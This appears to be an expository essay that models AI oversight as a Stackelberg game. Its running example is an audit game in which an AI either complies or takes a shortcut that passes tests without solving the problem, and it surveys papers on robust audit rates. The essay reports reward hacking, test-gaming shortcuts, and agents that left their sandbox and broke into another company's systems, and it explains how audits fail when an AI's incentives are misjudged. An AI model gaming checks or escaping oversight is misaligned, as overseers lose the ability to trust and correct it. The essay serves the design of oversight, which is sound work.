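# Robust commitment when the overseer's model of the AI's best response is wrong

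## An overseer who commits first and an AI system that responds

A Stackelberg game is a model in which one player, the leader, commits to a course of action, and another, the follower, sees it and then chooses. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who applied the model to two firms in one market and argued that a firm does better if it can fix its output first. People who oversee AI systems are often in the leader's position. They decide how many of a system's outputs to check, what to reward in training or which tools to allow, and the system's behaviour then adjusts. A leader chooses well by predicting how the follower will respond to each possible rule. An overseer's prediction may be wrong, and a rule tuned closely to a wrong prediction can lose most of its intended benefit.

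A commitment is a rule that the leader fixes before the follower acts and does not change afterwards. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a small game to show how a commitment can benefit the leader. Player 1 chooses Up or Down and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Up always gives player 1 one unit more than Down, so when the two choose at the same time, she plays Up, he plays Left, and each gets 1. If she can bind herself to Down, his better reply becomes Right and she gets 2. Merely saying that she will play Down achieves nothing, because he knows she could still gain a unit by switching to Up.

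She can do even better by committing to randomize. If she plays Down with probability just over one half and Up otherwise, player 2 still prefers Right, and she gets an expected payoff close to 2.5. In a mixed commitment like this, the leader fixes the probabilities, and the follower learns them but not which action was drawn.

### The audit game

An AI system does a series of jobs. On each one it can comply, which means doing the work as specified, or take a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The overseer audits each job with probability p, and an audit always detects a shortcut. The AI gets 0 for complying, 1 for an undetected shortcut and −3 for a detected one. The overseer gets 10 from compliant work, and each audit subtracts 4 from its payoff. A shortcut gives the overseer a net 0 whether or not it is audited, because catching one recovers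 4, which offsets the audit.

| | AI complies | AI takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | overseer 6, AI 0 | overseer 0, AI −3 |
| Overseer does not audit | overseer 10, AI 0 | overseer 0, AI 1 |

The follower's best response is the action that gives it the highest expected utility under the leader's commitment. At audit rate p, a shortcut brings the AI

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−3) = 1 − 4p,

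and complying brings 0. The AI therefore does better by complying when p is above 0.25 and better by taking the shortcut when p is below it; at exactly 0.25 the two are level. The overseer gets 0 at any rate below the threshold and 10 − 4p from the threshold up. Audits beyond 0.25 cost money and change nothing, so the optimal commitment is p = 0.25, and it is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

Game theorists call this solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) defines it as one maximization inside another. The inner one finds the leader's highest payoff u(x, a) among the actions a that are best responses to a commitment x, and the outer one picks the x that makes this payoff largest. The inner maximization means that a follower with several best responses chooses the one that is best for the leader, and the figure of 9 depends on that convention.

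Conitzer describes a general method for finding such a solution. For each follower action, the leader calculates the highest payoff it could get from a commitment that makes that action a best response, then chooses the commitment with the highest payoff overall. For complying, the overseer maximizes 10 − 4p subject to p ≥ 0.25 and gets 9. For the shortcut, p can be at most 0.25 and the overseer gets 0. In larger games, each of these calculations is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

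Suppose the overseer cannot commit, and the two choose at the same time. If there is any chance that the AI complies, the overseer does strictly better by not auditing, because it gets 10 rather than 6 when the AI complies and the same payoff either way when the AI takes the shortcut. But with no audits, the AI takes the shortcut. So in every Nash equilibrium the AI takes the shortcut with certainty, the overseer audits at some rate between 0 and 0.25, and the overseer gets 0.

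The maximin value, the payoff the leader can guarantee whatever the follower does, is 0 as well. A follower that took the shortcut regardless of consequences would keep the overseer's payoff at 0 at every audit rate, including p = 1. The leader advantage, the gain from committing first over choosing at the same time, is 9 − 0 = 9. All of the overseer's payoff in this game comes from committing first and from the AI responding as predicted.

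The overseer's payoff of zero under simultaneous play depends partly on the numbers chosen. If catching a shortcut left the overseer with a net 2 instead of 0, auditing would sometimes be worth doing for its own sake. In equilibrium, the overseer would audit a quarter of jobs and the AI would comply a third of the time, giving the overseer about 3.3. Commitment would still be worth 9, so its advantage would shrink to about 5.7. The advantage can never be negative if the follower best-responds. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved this in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showing that a leader who can commit to a mixture gets at least as much as in the Nash equilibria of the same game. Moving first helps an overseer only to the extent that some outcomes suit both sides better than others. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the advantage is zero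 because the best commitment earns only the maximin value.

For random auditing to work, the AI has to know the audit rate but not which jobs will be audited. An overseer who could only commit to a fixed action would have to audit every job, for a payoff of 6. If the overseer instead audited each job with probability 0.25 but let the AI see the result of the draw beforehand, the AI would comply on the audited jobs and cheat on the rest, and the overseer would average 0.25 × 6 = 1.5.

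Arms inspectors, tax authorities and ticket collectors face the same structure, which game theorists have long studied as inspection games. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their handbook survey *Inspection games*, treat an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it as a natural extension of the basic model. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, found that such an inspector can get a better result with the same randomized schedule as in simultaneous play, because the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain, instead of mixing legal and illegal acts. The contrast is stark in the audit game. An audit rate of 0.25 is also an equilibrium rate in simultaneous play, but there the AI takes the shortcut, because the overseer would stop auditing if the AI complied.

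### What an overseer can commit to

Audit rates are the simplest case. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), an analysis of agents who game an automated classifier, gives the general condition for deterrence: the audit probability times the severity of the penalty must be at least the value of the gaming. In the audit game, detection lowers the AI's payoff by 4 (from 1 to −3) and a shortcut is worth 1, which again gives p ≥ 1/4. An audit rate is also hard to maintain. Once the AI is complying, each audit loses the overseer 4 and gains nothing, so an overseer who sees a long clean record has a standing reason to audit less. Software that selects jobs for audit at random, and that nobody can quietly switch off, would make the rate a full commitment.

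A reward function is a different kind of commitment. The designer writes it down, and a training process then searches for the behaviour that scores best under it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the reward function as the designer's commitment and the trained agent's optimal policy as the follower's best response. The paper applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs and then optimize a language model against it. The usual penalty for straying from a reference model limits how far the follower may go. In this account, reward hacking, where a system scores highly in a way nobody intended, is an ordinary best response to a badly specified commitment.

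In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) apply the same setup to network security. The leader has a limited budget of extra reward to place at chosen states of a network, for example by planting fake hosts. The follower is an attacker who plans a route through the network to maximize total reward, and the leader wants the attacker to end up at the decoys. Wu, Ma and colleagues found that the leader's payoff can drop sharply after a small error in the assumed reward, because the attacker's best response jumps from one plan to another, as the best response in the audit game does at 0.25.

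Deployment permissions let the overseer remove actions from the AI system's options instead of penalizing them. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, mention human approval for critical actions and restricted access to sensitive tools as ways to limit the harm from a misaligned system. A permission enforced by software protects only against the actions it covers, but it is probably easier to keep to than an audit rate, because the overseer does not have to keep running checks that find nothing.

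### Oversight as a game in recent papers

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the recent model closest to the audit game. In it, a solver produces an answer and an auditor decides whether to check it. The solver's incentive to behave is the audit probability times the difference between the reward for good work and the punishment for bad, minus a temptation term for misbehaving. With a reward of 0, a punishment of −4 and a temptation of 1, the solver has the same incentives as the audit game's AI, and the same threshold audit probability of a quarter. The auditor, though, is a second trained model with incentives of its own, so the basic game is simultaneous, and under the paper's assumptions its only equilibrium is mixed. Harsher penalties deter the solver, which gives the auditor less reason to check.

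The leader in their set-up is the person overseeing both models, who fixes a set of rewards, lets the solver and auditor train against it, measures the outcome and then picks the next set. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter coding model. When a controller revised the rewards between rounds of training, the share of samples in which the solver offered wrong code fell from 0.619 to 0.286, while under fixed rewards it stayed near 0.6. On a separate set of 400 coding problems, the share was 0.57 for the model trained with revised rewards and 0.84 for one of the fixed-reward versions, but the model trained with revised rewards also declined to answer more often and solved fewer problems overall. They trained each variant only once, so the exact sizes of these differences are somewhat uncertain.

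In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), a principal first commits to a probability of auditing each kind of claim, at a fixed cost per audit. Applicants for a benefit or a loan, who are people rather than AI systems, then decide whether to misport their claims. Where several equilibria are possible, Das and colleagues assume that the applicants settle on the one that is worst for the principal. They find that the principal gains nothing by waiting to see the pattern of claims before setting the audit rates, under assumptions that include a population so large that no single report shifts the pattern. This is mildly good news for overseers who would rather commit to a simple rule in advance.

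In other models, the two sides move at the same time. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI agent chooses at each step whether to act on its own ("play") or defer ("ask"), while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct or stop an action only if the agent asked and the human chose to oversee. Overman and Bayati prove that a move towards autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human, provided that asking is a burden on the agent and that the game has what they call a potential structure, in which one shared function tracks each player's gains from changing its own behaviour. They present these conditions as a specification for the designer to meet. The conditions fail in the audit game, where at a low audit rate the AI gains 1 by switching to the shortcut and the overseer loses nearly 10.

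*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the same four moves and gives both sides the same reward, so neither has a reason to cheat, but oversight still fails. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken, and only the robot's sensors can tell. The operator puts the chance of a broken bracket at 30%, which makes the grasp worth 49 on average, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking reduces the shared reward by 100, so the robot doesn't ask even when the bracket is broken, and the load falls. If both could rely on a question to mean "broken bracket", she would stop the grasp, and the pair would gain 96 on average over always going ahead. Tong calls this shortfall the price of oversight communication that is not credible. If the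 operator committed in advance to halting any grasp the robot asked about, the pair would get the same benefit, which is a case for commitment even between players with identical aims.

Kim and colleagues make the most explicit call to bring Stackelberg methods into AI safety. They start from security games, in which a defender with too few guards commits to a randomized patrol and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. The US Federal Air Marshals, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have all scheduled patrols this way. Kim and colleagues propose using the same approach to decide which training data to audit, where to send scarce evaluators, and which model to trust with which task. Their attacker is usually a person, such as an annotator who corrupts preference data, or else a stand-in for the worst possible failure; they expressly avoid attributing agency to the AI model.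 They grant that real attackers rarely see the whole audit policy, but defend assuming that they do as cautious, since a policy that holds up under partial leaks should also hold up in milder conditions. They also acknowledge that nobody has good estimates of the payoffs, which keep shifting in open-ended deployment.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026), the leader and follower are both language models, and neither is an overseer. The leader writes a response, and the follower, having seen it, writes an alternative meant to make a group of preference models disagree about which is better. The aim is to find the evaluator's errors because optimization against a fixed evaluator tends to exploit them, a problem that directly concerns overseers.

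### Where the fit is loose

A best response assumes a follower that maximizes a stable utility, which a trained system may not have. When Agarwal and colleagues write that rewards "incentivize" a behaviour, they mean only that the training signal makes it locally more probable, and they do not assume that the model reasons about rewards. On this reading, the numbers 0, 1 and −3 summarize what training or prompting tends to produce. Training in response to the rule may also change what the system pursues. The leader-follower model seems to fit best where optimization against the rule is strong and lasts long enough to approach a best response.

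The leader's commitment is the other weak point in the model, because overseers patch reward functions, tighten permissions and cut audits when budgets shrink. Whether a revised rule still counts as a commitment depends largely on how quickly the overseer revises it relative to how quickly the AI adapts. Garrido-Merchán notes that if the follower trains to convergence between the leader's updates, the game is a Stackelberg game, and that if both update at the same rate, it is a simultaneous game with a different solution. In the audit game, the two solutions yield 9 and 0 respectively. There is a little evidence that slower revision also works better in practice. When Agarwal and colleagues held computing effort constant, changing the reward less often and training longer between changes gave better results than changing it frequently.

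Even where the leader-follower picture fits, the overseer can have the follower wrong. Wu and colleagues single out ties, misjudged rewards and imperfect rationality as the weak points of reward design. For an overseer of AI systems the possible errors are these:

- The utilities may be off: if an undetected shortcut is worth 2 to the AI instead of 1, compliance requires a rate of 0.4, and auditing a quarter of jobs earns the overseer 0.
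- The AI may decide in some way other than by maximizing, for instance by settling for an action that is almost as good as the best one or by choosing the worse action now and then.
- The list of actions may be too short, as when agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 left their isolated environment in pursuit of a score and, as Formenti and colleagues recount, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
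- The AI may not observe the rule, in which case it responds to the audit rate that it believes in, and a true rate of 0.3 deters nothing if the believed rate is 0.1.

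## Checking how fragile the optimal rule is

The best rule in the audit game, p = 0.25, leaves the AI exactly indifferent between complying and taking the shortcut. Optimal mixed commitments usually have this property. The leader gives up some payoff to induce the response it wants, so it gives up only as much as that response requires and stops where the follower is about to switch. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, observe that such ties occur throughout security games, because algorithms that use scarce guards efficiently don't put too many or too few on any target.

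Suppose the overseer has slightly underestimated what an undetected shortcut is worth to the AI, and the true figure is 1.2 instead of 1. At audit rate p, the shortcut now brings the AI

(1 − p) × 1.2 + p × (−3) = 1.2 − 4.2p,

so compliance requires p of at least 1.2/4.2, or about 0.286. At p = 0.25 the shortcut is worth 0.15 to the AI, which takes it on every job, and the overseer gets 0 instead of 9. Had the overseer known the true figure, it could have audited 28.6% of jobs and received 8.86. An error in the other direction does little harm. If the true gain is 0.8, a rate of 0.21 would be enough, and the overseer who audits a quarter of jobs gets 9 where 9.16 was possible. The size of the underestimate hardly matters either, since a true gain of 1.001 would also bring the payoff down to 0.

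### Why theorists assume that ties go the leader's way

Even with the AI's utilities exactly right, the payoff of 9 depends on the AI breaking a tie in the overseer's favour. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) gives a common justification for this assumption, which is that it is reasonable to expect a single indifferent follower to help the leader, since the follower loses nothing by helping. But the follower also loses nothing by refusing. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, doubt that a follower's rationality implies either kindness or spite.

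*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) gives a better defence, which doesn't rely on the follower's goodwill. If the follower always breaks ties against the leader, the overseer gets 0 at p = 0.25 but 10 − 4p at any higher rate, so it can get 8.99 or 8.999 but never quite 9. The paper shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, and that in generic games this interval shrinks to a single point. A generic game is one without special coincidences among its payoffs; drawing the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution gives a generic game with probability one. In such games, a leader facing a hostile tie-breaker can get as close as it likes to the optimistic payoff.

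At the optimal commitment, the wanted response ties for best. The leader can break the tie by mixing in any amount, however small, of another commitment that makes the wanted response strictly best. In the audit game, auditing every job makes compliance better for the AI by 3. Mixing in 1% of that rule gives p = 0.2575, at which the AI prefers compliance by 0.03 and the overseer gets 8.97. Player 1 in Conitzer's game makes the same kind of shift when she plays Down slightly more than half the time.

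The argument works only if some commitment makes the wanted response strictly best, and there may be no such commitment. Suppose the overseer can undo a shortcut that it catches but cannot penalize it, so that the AI gets 0 when caught. The shortcut is then worth 1 − p to the AI, which is more than the 0 from complying unless p = 1, when the two are equal. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the overseer audits everything, the AI complies and the overseer gets 6. If the AI breaks the tie by taking the shortcut instead, the overseer gets 0, and no other audit rate helps. This game is not generic, since any penalty at all would fix the problem, but an overseer could easily end up in it.

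Guo and colleagues found the same failure in security games where one patrol must cover several targets together. In one of their examples, the defender can guard either targets 1, 2 and 3 as a group or target 4 alone. An attacker gains 1, 2 or 3 from hitting the corresponding target in the group if it is unguarded, and loses the same amount if it is guarded. The defender gains 100 from stopping an attack on target 2 and far less elsewhere. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender guards the group half the time. All three targets in it are then worth 0 to the attacker, who is assumed to choose target 2, so the defender expects 50. But if the defender guards the group slightly less often, the attacker prefers target 3, and if she guards it slightly more often, he prefers target 1. No adjustment makes target 2 his only best choice, and near this rule the defender can count on only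 about 0. If she instead guards the group 9/14 of the time, the attacker chooses target 4 and she expects about 8.8.

Guo and colleagues also generated random games with 400 to 800 targets and three or five patrols. Across ten settings, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium overstated the payoff the defender could induce with a nearby rule in 18% to 38% of games, and in 4% to 14% some other rule had a better guarantee. Their remedy is to drop every follower action that the defender can never make strictly best for the follower, then optimize as usual. This took almost no extra computing time. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the problem disappears if the defender can leave any single target out of a patrol. An overseer may lack that freedom if its one check covers several behaviours at once.

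Attitudes to risk can also undermine the defence. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, argues that favourable tie-breaking needs its own justification when players dislike uncertain rewards. In his examples, a cautious leader wants the follower to split evenly between two actions, because the split hedges against an unknown state of the world. The follower is willing to split at only one commitment and plays a single action at every other. In one example, any shift away from that commitment, however small, cuts the leader's valuation from 0.5 to 0.25. Sinha also gives conditions under which a risk-averse follower has a single best response to every rule, and that response changes continuously with the rule. Such a follower would hedge gradually, so the sudden drop in the audit game would not occur.

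### With probability one, pure or unstable

Von Stengel and Zamir's result is about the payoff a leader can approach, whereas Bulinski, White and Nguyen study the optimal rule itself in *Pure or Unstable*. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response to the leader's commitment that gives the leader strictly less. The gap is the leader's equilibrium payoff minus the leader's worst payoff from any best response to that commitment. In the audit game, the gap is 9.

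Their first theorem fixes the follower's utilities and draws the leader's at random from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the optimal commitment is unique and is either pure (it puts all its probability on one action) or mixed and unstable. The second theorem draws both players' utilities at random. With probability one, there is again a single optimal commitment, which is stable if it is pure and unstable if it is mixed.

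The proof is mostly geometric. The follower's utilities divide the leader's possible commitments into regions, one for each follower action, in which that action is a best response. In the audit game, the shortcut is a best response from 0 to 0.25, and compliance is a best response from 0.25 to 1. Within each region, the leader's payoff is linear in the commitment, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. There are finitely many corners (here 0, 0.25 and 1), and randomly drawn leader payoffs almost never give two of them the same value, so the optimum is almost always unique.

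If the optimal corner is a mixed commitment, the leader can shift a little probability between two actions in either direction. If both shifts stayed inside the region, the commitment would lie between two other points of the region and could not be a corner. At least one shift must therefore cross into a neighbouring region, so the commitment is on a border, where a second follower action is also a best response. The leader's payoffs from the two responses are weighted averages of separately drawn numbers, so they are equal with probability zero. In the paper's smallest example, the leader and follower have two actions each and the follower wants to match the leader. A mixed optimum is stable there only if the leader's two payoffs from one follower action have the same sum as its two payoffs from the other.

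A pure commitment produces a tie only if two entries in the follower's payoff table are equal, which random drawing rules out. A fixed table may contain such a tie. In the audit game without a penalty, for example, auditing every job is a pure commitment but is unstable because of a tie. This example shows why the first theorem leaves the stability of pure commitments open.

None of this contradicts von Stengel and Zamir. The leader can move just inside the border while losing almost nothing, but there the follower also loses almost nothing by choosing the other action. At p = 0.2575, an AI that takes the shortcut forgoes 0.03 and the overseer loses 8.97. If the AI's true gain from an undetected shortcut is 1.05, the threshold rises to 0.259 and the AI forgoes nothing by taking it. The small shift therefore resolves ties but does little to address misspecification.

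In a third theorem, Bulinski and his co-authors address how bad the wrong response is likely to be by drawing the leader's payoffs uniformly between −W and W. The probability that the optimum is mixed and has a gap of at most Δ is then no more than a constant times Δ/W, where the constant depends only on how many actions each player has. For a game with the audit game's follower, which has a single mixed corner and a single pair of responses, their argument gives a probability of at most 2Δ/W. If the overseer's payoffs ranged from −10 to 10, a mixed optimum with a gap of 0.5 or less would occur in at most a tenth of random cases.

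So mixed optima with negligible gaps are rare. Large gaps may still be uncommon, since the optimum may often be pure. The constant also grows with the number of corners and follower actions, so the bound may be too loose to be useful in a large game. And the theorem averages over random payoffs, whereas an overseer has one particular game with payoffs that somebody designed. The theorem also doesn't give the probability that the follower picks the harmful response, which depends on how the follower makes mistakes.

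An overseer might avoid this instability by choosing games where the optimal commitment is pure, but would then gain nothing from committing in a generic game. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that a pure optimal commitment in such a game forms a Nash equilibrium together with the follower's response, so the leader could have had the same payoff without committing. To beat every Nash equilibrium, the leader's optimal commitment has to be mixed, and by the second theorem above it is then almost surely unstable.

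A suboptimal rule can keep some of the advantage of commitment without the instability. For example, auditing every job earns the overseer 6, compared with 0 without commitment, and the AI's payoff is 3 higher if it complies than if it doesn't.

Zero-sum games don't have this problem. Two responses that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader, so the gap is zero. The follower's best response is also the worst one for the leader, so a follower that departs from it cannot hurt the leader. This is consistent with the theorems because independently drawn payoffs form a zero-sum game with probability zero. Leonardos and Melolidakis extend the result to a wider class of competitive games, in which a player who gains by changing its action never benefits the other, and a player who changes its action without affecting its own payoff doesn't affect the other's either. In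 these games too, the leader is safe but gains nothing by moving first.

### The margin check

Before adopting a rule, an overseer can find out how close it is to a border. The check uses the same estimates as the optimization did:

1. For each action that the follower might take, calculate its expected utility under the planned rule. The margin is the difference between the best action and the second best.
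2. For every action close to the best, calculate the leader's own payoff if the follower takes it instead.
3. If the margin is zero or very small, find out whether any rule could widen it. Guo and colleagues do this with a linear program that searches for the rule under which the wanted action beats all the others by the most. If the answer is zero, no shift will help.

In the audit game, the AI's margin for complying is 4p − 1. The last column below shows 3p/(1 − p), the largest gain from an undetected shortcut at which the AI would still be willing to comply.

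| Audit rate | AI's margin for complying | Overseer's payoff if the AI complies | Overseer's payoff if it takes the shortcut | Largest gain the rule withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.26 | 0.04 | 8.96 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 8.80 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 | no limit |

The planned rule fails the check badly, with a margin of 0 and a loss of 9 if the AI switches. The third step is more reassuring, because auditing every job would widen the margin to 3. In the version without a penalty, no audit rate can widen the margin above 0, so the overseer would have to change the payoffs instead.

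Whether a margin is large enough depends on the likely error in the overseer's estimates. If the AI's gain could be 0.2 higher than assumed, the value of a shortcut at p = 0.26 rises by 0.74 × 0.2, or about 0.15, which is more than the margin of 0.04. At p = 0.30 it rises by 0.14, so the margin of 0.20 is enough. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) approaches the question of how much margin to choose by planning against every response within a small distance of the best.

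With more than two actions, looking only at the AI's second choice can be misleading. Suppose the AI could also do a careless job, which is always worth 0.1 less to it than complying and gives the overseer 7 before audit costs. At p = 0.30, careless work is the AI's second choice, and a switch to it would lower the overseer's payoff from 8.8 to 5.8. The shortcut is worth only 0.1 less to the AI than careless work, and a switch to it would lower the overseer's payoff to 0.

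## Adding a margin against near-best responses

An overseer who wants a safer rule must decide how wide a margin to leave and which responses to rule out. Gan and colleagues settle both with a single number, δ (delta). A response is near-best if it leaves the follower less than δ worse off than its best response would. The leader plans as if the follower will choose whichever near-best response is worst for the leader.

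In symbols, the near-best responses to a commitment x are

BR_δ(x) = { j : u_f(x, j) > max u_f(x, j′) − δ },

where u_f is the follower's utility and the maximum runs over all its actions j′. A δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment that achieves

u_RSE(δ) = max over x of [ min over j in BR_δ(x) of u_l(x, j) ],

where u_l is the leader's utility. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium has a maximum in place of the inner minimum and looks only at exact best responses.

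In the audit game, the AI's payoff from complying exceeds its payoff from the shortcut by 4p − 1. The shortcut stops being a near-best response once this difference reaches δ, so the lowest safe audit rate is p = (1 + δ)/4. For δ = 0.2, the rate is 0.30 and the overseer's payoff is 8.8, down from 9 at δ = 0.

The definition says "less than δ" and not "at most δ" for a technical reason. If a shortcut that costs the AI exactly 0.2 counted as near-best, a rate of 0.30 would fail while every rate above it succeeded. The overseer could always gain a little by moving closer to 0.30, and no rule would be optimal. With the strict inequality, Gan and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists in every game for every positive δ. (COBRA, an earlier algorithm for security games, and its successor MATCH also plan for slightly suboptimal followers; a later section covers both.)

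### One margin for several causes of error

Suppose the overseer estimates every entry in the AI's payoff table with an error of at most e. An action's expected utility is a weighted average of these entries, so its error is also at most e. The AI's true best response is worth at least as much to it as the action the overseer predicts. The overseer may rate the true best response too low by e and the predicted action too high by e, so the true best response can look at most 2e worse. A margin δ slightly above 2e is therefore enough to include the true best response, whatever the rule.

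When e = 0.1, in the worst case complying is really worth −0.1 to the AI, an undetected shortcut is worth 1.1, and a detected one is worth −2.9. At p = 0.30, the shortcut is worth 1.1 − 4 × 0.30 = −0.1 on average, the same as complying. At any higher rate, complying is strictly better.

The same margin also covers errors that don't involve utilities. An AI that believes the audit rate is 0.26 when it is 0.30 still complies, because it would switch only if it believed the rate was below 0.25. An AI that accepts any option less than 0.2 worse than its best also complies. One margin can cover several small errors, whose effects add up. Suppose the overseer's estimates are off by 0.05 (which uses 0.10 of the margin), the AI underestimates the audit rate by one percentage point (another 0.04), and it accepts any option less than 0.06 worse than the one it thinks is best. A δ of 0.2 is just enough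 for all three. No δ covers an action that is missing from the overseer's table, because that action could be worth any amount to the AI.

An overseer who knows the cause of the error can usually protect itself with a smaller loss of payoff. If the overseer is unsure only about the AI's gain from an undetected shortcut, which could be as high as 1.2, an audit rate of about 0.286 is enough and gives a payoff of 8.86. Treating the same uncertainty as a general error of e = 0.2 gives δ = 0.4, an audit rate of 0.35 and a payoff of 8.6. The payoff is 0.26 lower because the higher rate also protects against errors that this overseer has ruled out.

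Gan and colleagues also study how to get good estimates. Their learner can try any pair of actions and take noisy readings of both players' payoffs, then plan with a margin of δ + 2e. If the readings stay within the range of possible payoffs, then by their formula, it takes about 4,000 readings of each of the audit game's four action pairs to bring e down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. An overseer of a trained AI system is in a worse position because it sees what the system does but not how much the system values each outcome, so its value for e will be partly a guess.

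### How much of the leader's advantage survives

How much a leader loses by building in a margin depends on how strongly its rules can influence the follower. For each follower action, there is a rule that makes that action better for the follower than all others by the widest margin. The inducibility gap, Δ, is the smallest of these margins. In the audit game, the overseer can favour compliance by up to 3 (by auditing every job) and the shortcut by up to 1 (by auditing none), so the gap is 1. The paper follows its definition with a "minimax" formula that picks the rule before the action instead of after it, which would require one rule that favours every action at once. No such rule can exist, and the proof uses the definition given here.

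The main result concerns payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1 for both players. If δ is positive and smaller than Δ, then

u_RSE(δ) ≥ u_SSE − δ/Δ,

where u_SSE is the leader's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

The proof constructs a rule that does at least this well. Let x\* be the standard optimal commitment and j\* the response the leader wants. By the definition of the gap, some other commitment x′ makes j\* better for the follower than every alternative by at least Δ. The leader mixes the two:

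x̂ = (1 − δ/Δ) x\* + (δ/Δ) x′.

Under x\*, the follower likes j\* at least as much as anything else. Under x′, it prefers j\* by at least Δ. Under the mixture it therefore prefers j\* by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, which leaves j\* as the only near-best response. The leader's payoff is

(1 − δ/Δ) u_SSE + (δ/Δ) u_l(x′, j\*).

The second term cannot be negative, because payoffs are at least 0, so the leader gets at least (1 − δ/Δ) u_SSE. Since u_SSE is at most 1, this is at least u_SSE − δ/Δ. The best robust rule does at least as well as x̂.

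Applying the bound to the audit game requires dividing the overseer's payoffs by 10 and the AI's by 4, the width of the range from −3 to 1. The standard payoff becomes 0.9, the gap becomes 0.25, and a margin of 0.2 becomes 0.05. The theorem guarantees at least 0.9 − 0.05/0.25 = 0.70, while the actual robust value is 0.88.

The construction itself produces the best robust rate. An audit rate of 0.50 favours compliance by exactly the gap, and mixing 80% of the standard rule with 20% of that one gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.30. The difference arises because the bound treats x′ as worthless to the leader. An overseer who audits half the jobs still gets 0.8, and a fifth of that adds 0.16 to the 0.72 from the standard rule. The bound will be closer to the true value in games where the only way to influence the follower is ruinous for the leader.

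The next table gives the results in the audit game's original units. The overseer would get 0 without commitment, so its guaranteed payoff equals the leader advantage that remains.

| Margin δ | Audit rate | Guaranteed payoff | Lower bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard solution) | 0.25 | 9 if the AI responds as predicted | – |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 8.8 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 8.6 | 5 |
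| 1 | 0.50 | 8 | none, since δ is not below the gap |
| 3 | 1.00 | 6 | none |
| above 3 | any | 0 | none |

The value falls as 9 − δ until the overseer is auditing everything, then drops from 6 to 0, because no audit rate can leave the AI more than 3 worse off for taking the shortcut. The theorem gives no guarantee from δ = 1 onwards, although the overseer could still protect itself well up to δ = 3. The guarantee ends early because the gap is the smallest of all the margins, including the one for the shortcut, which the overseer doesn't want to induce.

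The bound also gives a rough test of whether committing is still worthwhile. In scaled payoffs, a leader keeps some advantage over simultaneous play if δ/Δ is smaller than its advantage under exact prediction. In the audit game, this condition holds when δ is below 0.9 in the AI's original units, which is cautious because the true limit is 3. The comparison slightly favors simultaneous play because its payoff assumes a follower that makes no errors.

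Gan and colleagues prove that the robust value never rises as δ grows and always lies between the standard payoff and the maximin value. When δ is below the gap, the robust value changes gradually with δ, unlike the standard rule's payoff, because the robust leader chooses a new rule for each δ. If the gap is positive, the robust value approaches the standard payoff as δ approaches zero. The gap is zero in the version of the audit game without a penalty, where the standard payoff is 6 but the robust value is 0 for any positive δ.

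*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) contains a related result for a leader who has only an estimate of the follower's utilities and wants a near-optimal rule for the true utilities. The construction again mixes in a rule that favours the wanted response. If the gap in the estimated game is more than five times the error allowance, the leader's loss is at most proportional to the error divided by the gap. Both results depend on this ratio, so an overseer whose penalties have little effect on the AI needs much better estimates than one whose penalties are severe.

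### Large margins and small gaps

Using the standard rule when errors seem small and the maximin rule when they seem large can't always replace the robust equilibrium. Gan and colleagues give a game in which the leader loses a quarter of the payoff range with either rule. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 1, ½ | ¼, ½ | 0, 0 |
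| Leader plays 2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays 3 | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ | ¼, ½ |

In the standard solution, the leader plays 1 and hopes the follower answers with A, but B is just as good for the follower and leaves the leader with ¼. The maximin rule is to play 3, which guarantees ¼ against every response, including C. If δ is no more than ½, the leader can safely play 2 and get ½, because the follower would lose ½ by answering with C. No rule can separate A from B here, so the gap is zero and the theorem gives no useful guarantee, but planning with a margin still doubles the guaranteed payoff from ¼ to ½.

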